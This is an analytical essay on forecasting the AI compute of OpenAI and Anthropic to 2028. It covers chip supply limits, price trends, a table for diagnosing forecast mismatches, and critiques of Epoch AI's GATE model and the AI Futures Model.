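For OpenAI, a reasonable forecast is about 6 million H100e, with a 90% range of roughly 4.5 to 8 million. The close agreement between the methods shouldn't narrow that range much, because an error in the estimate of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 would move both forecasts in the same direction. Both methods start from that estimate, and the $1.60 price comes from dividing OpenAI's bill by it.

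### Two developers to the end of 2028

The next table extends the example by two years for OpenAI and Anthropic, using illustrative inputs. Both companies quadruple their compute each year, and the other three large developers together grow theirs 2.5x. Chip sales grow 2.2x a year after 2026, about what 70% growth in data centre spending and 30% better chips would give. The price starts at $1.40 and falls by a factor of 1.3 each year.

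| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running chips, millions of H100e | 41 | 101 | 230 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 9.7 | 39 | 155 |
| Other three large developers | 7.8 | 20 | 49 |
| Left for everyone else | 24 | 42 | 26 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of running chips | 23% | 39% | 68% |
| Price per H100e-hour | $1.40 | $1.08 | $0.83 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's compute bill, yearly rate | $119bn | $366bn | $1.1tn |

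Around the middle of 2028, the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic are forecast to add starts to exceed the world's supply of new chips. In the second half of the year, the two companies would add 78 million H100e, while the whole world would install only 77 million. Other users' compute would peak at about 45 million H100e in the spring and then fall by more than 40% by December.

Money becomes a problem a year earlier, at least for OpenAI. At the end of 2027, Anthropic's part of the bill is about $136 billion a year, within the middle case for its budget above, while OpenAI's is $230 billion. If OpenAI's revenue tripled during 2027 to $150 billion and its other costs rose to $50 billion, investors would still have to supply $130 billion a year, two and a half times what they supply in the 2026 estimate. Tripling is a generous assumption, because OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October or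 November.

Suppose the money is available anyway. To make 2028 fit the chip supply, the forecaster can let everyone else's compute grow 1.5x that year, to 63 million H100e. That leaves 118 million for OpenAI and Anthropic, so their compute grows 3x instead of 4x. If they still spend $1.1 trillion a year, they pay $1.09 per H100e-hour instead of $0.83, about the same as in 2027, because the shortage cancels out the savings from a year of improvement in chips.

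The alternative is to assume more supply. If sales grew 2.5x a year instead of 2.2x, everyone else would have about 64 million H100e at the end of 2028, and the conflict would move to 2029. But the data centres for those chips would have to be under construction well before the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its first 100,000-chip cluster in 122 days, but puts typical lead times at one to two years for clusters of that size and one to three years for very large data centres. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, will take four or five years. So by late 2027, a forecaster should be able to check most of the sites that a high forecast for 2028 depends on.

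### What a mismatch suggests

When the two methods disagree, the pattern often points to the input that is wrong.

| Symptom | Input to suspect | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spending gives much less compute than chip counts or power | A yearly total used as a year-end rate, or a price that is too high | Growth during the year; cheaper custom chips |
| The budget buys far more than the assumed share, for one developer | Revenue growth, or non-compute costs set too low | The latest quarter's growth; the cloud companies' part of sales |
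| The same happens for every developer | Price too low, or an outdated supply forecast | New long-term contracts; chip makers' latest sales |
| The assumed share costs more than the developer can pay | Share too high, or a missing source of finance | Funding rounds; a parent company's spending |
| Spending divided by compute is far above market rents | Construction costs or several years of commitments counted in one year | The schedule of payments |
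| Spending divided by compute is below the cost of new hardware | An incomplete bill, or too many chips | Prepayments; whether power figures include cooling |
| The share jumps by a third or more without a new contract | A mix of sold and running chips, or of gigawatts and H100e | Definitions on both sides of the division |
| Everyone else's compute shrinks | Growth rates chosen separately for each developer | The sum of all the shares |
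| Compute is right, but the share and the stock are both wrong | Two errors that cancel | Separate scores for each input |
| The methods agree almost exactly | One estimate used to set an input of the other | Where the price came from |

It is best to check dates and definitions before doubting the economics, because checking them takes minutes and mistakes in them changed the estimates above by 30% to 70%.

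### GATE, where investment responds to expected returns

In the procedure above, the forecaster makes the supply and money estimates agree by hand. Some models try to do this automatically by letting the return on AI determine how much compute people build. Epoch AI's *GATE* is the most complete example among the models discussed here.

GATE divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI. Investment in AI buys chips, or research that improves chips and software. More compute lets AI systems do more kinds of work and supplies more AI labour for each kind, which raises output and provides more money to invest. A single imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each date to maximise a typical household's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

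The return on a chip is therefore the extra consumption it makes possible later. If the planner expects AI to automate valuable work soon, it is worth giving up some consumption now to buy chips. The planner keeps buying chips until spending another dollar on them would bring no more benefit than consuming the dollar or investing it elsewhere.

Adjustment costs prevent the planner from building everything at once. Epoch AI's documentation gives an equation for them, which can be rearranged to show how many times more each chip costs because of the hurry:

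cost multiplier = ((a × x + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x).

Here x is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a is the time needed to expand comfortably, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. The defaults are two years for a and 4 for χ. With these values, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 1.3 times as much per chip as expanding very slowly, adding 50% costs 3.75 times as much, and adding 100% costs 10 times as much. This multiplier serves the same purpose as the higher price in step 5.

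The default looks too steep for recent years. Taken literally, it makes chips about 18 times as expensive when the stock triples in a year and 30% of existing chips wear out. The stock did roughly triple in 2025, but the price of an H100e-hour fell. Epoch AI based the two-year figure on a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. The supply of AI chips grew faster partly because manufacturers switched existing production lines to AI chips. The default may suit the period after manufacturers run out of lines to switch better than it suits 2025.

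GATE's results also depend on investors' beliefs. By default, the model's investors are certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that under the model's assumptions, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level when the model came out in 2025. Actual spending on AI data centres was approaching 1% of world output in 2026. Real investors' doubts could explain some of the difference.

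An optional part of the model adds such doubts. In the documentation's example, investors give a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do everything. Until AI passes the halfway mark, they invest less than they would if they were certain. Once it does, they drop the first possibility and divide its 50% equally between the other two, which become 55% and 45%. Ordinary probability theory would give 60% and 40%, so these investors become slightly too optimistic.

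Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, using data on actual investment and a model of rare productivity booms to infer how much growth investors expect from AI. This can help a forecaster choose the beliefs to put into a model like GATE. But it would be partly circular to justify a forecast of high spending with beliefs inferred from today's spending, which may itself be a mistake.

GATE's main limitation for forecasting the leading developer's compute is that it contains no companies. Epoch AI chose a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. The model can therefore provide a possible path for the world stock, but the developer's share, revenue and rental price must come from other sources. Epoch AI also warns that it does not consider GATE's outputs its own forecasts, and that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns.

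### Revenue in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, the successor to the models behind AI 2027, includes both revenue and compute but links them in only one direction. It mainly projects how far AI systems can automate and speed up research on AI software. One milestone in that projection is the date when AI can take over all of the leading company's coding. Finding that date requires an estimate of the *effective compute* (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) at which AI becomes capable enough.

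One of the three ways to set that requirement uses revenue. The AI Futures Project fits a curve relating the leading developer's revenue to an index of AI capabilities, then guesses how much revenue the developer will have when coding is fully automated. The curve turns that revenue into the capability needed, which the model converts into effective compute. The model then uses its projections of compute and software progress to estimate when the developer will reach that level.

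In the model's published descriptions, revenue has no effect on compute. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and the number of human researchers enter as time series that the forecasters prepare in advance, so the developer in the model buys no more chips if its sales double. Compute does affect revenue, because slower data centre growth slows progress on the index and therefore sales.

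The compute series also matters a good deal. When the forecasters replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, they assumed slower growth in the leader's compute and workforce, which alone delayed their median date for a superhuman coder by about a year. By the August 2026 update they had not revised the series again, though one of them wrote that he now expected more capital spending on AI. The model's estimate of how capable AI had to become therefore reflected the 2026 revenue surge, while its compute inputs predated it.

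The December version kept revenue out of the model. As a separate check, the forecasters extrapolated AI company revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1x a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. They gave this result some weight but admitted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off. The procedure above raises another difficulty, because if compute took half of that revenue, it would cost $50 trillion a year, more than 40% of today's world output.

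Whitfill and colleagues have no link from revenue to compute either, since they take OpenAI's own spending forecast as given.

### What a link adds and what it costs

A model that links revenue and compute can't project booming sales that have no effect on the chip fleet, or a huge fleet with no source of funding. It also lets forecasters estimate effects that two separate projections can't capture, such as how much less compute the leader will have in three years if investors lose confidence now.

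Combining the two methods requires new assumptions, most of which are harder to check than a share or a growth rate. The modeller has to specify what investors expect, how quickly they react, how steeply costs rise when everyone builds at once, and how much revenue more capable AI brings in. A combined model may also need a rule for how companies divide their chips among different uses. A commenter on the AI Futures Model asked why it uses fixed percentages instead of the best possible division, and one of its developers replied that it was unclear what "best" should mean. For example, a company that wanted the most capable model by December would use all its compute for experiments until some date and then all of it for training, which is an unnatural way to run a laboratory.

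A feedback loop between compute and revenue also magnifies errors. Suppose 1% more compute brings 0.5% more revenue, and 1% more revenue brings 0.8% more compute. Each round of the loop then adds 0.4 times the previous round's change, so an initial error of 10% in compute grows to about 17% (10% divided by 1 − 0.4). If the product of the two effects were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the same error would grow to 50%. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

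For a forecast one or two years ahead, a simple rule is probably better than a full model. Under this rule, each extra dollar of yearly revenue adds a fixed amount to the compute budget about a year later. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute per dollar of sales in the third quarter of 2026, and it bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. If its revenue run rate is $30 billion above the forecast, the next year's compute budget therefore rises by about $17 billion, enough for 1.5 million H100e at $1.30 an hour. The forecaster can check the rule's only two inputs, the 58 cents and the delay, against each new set of accounts.
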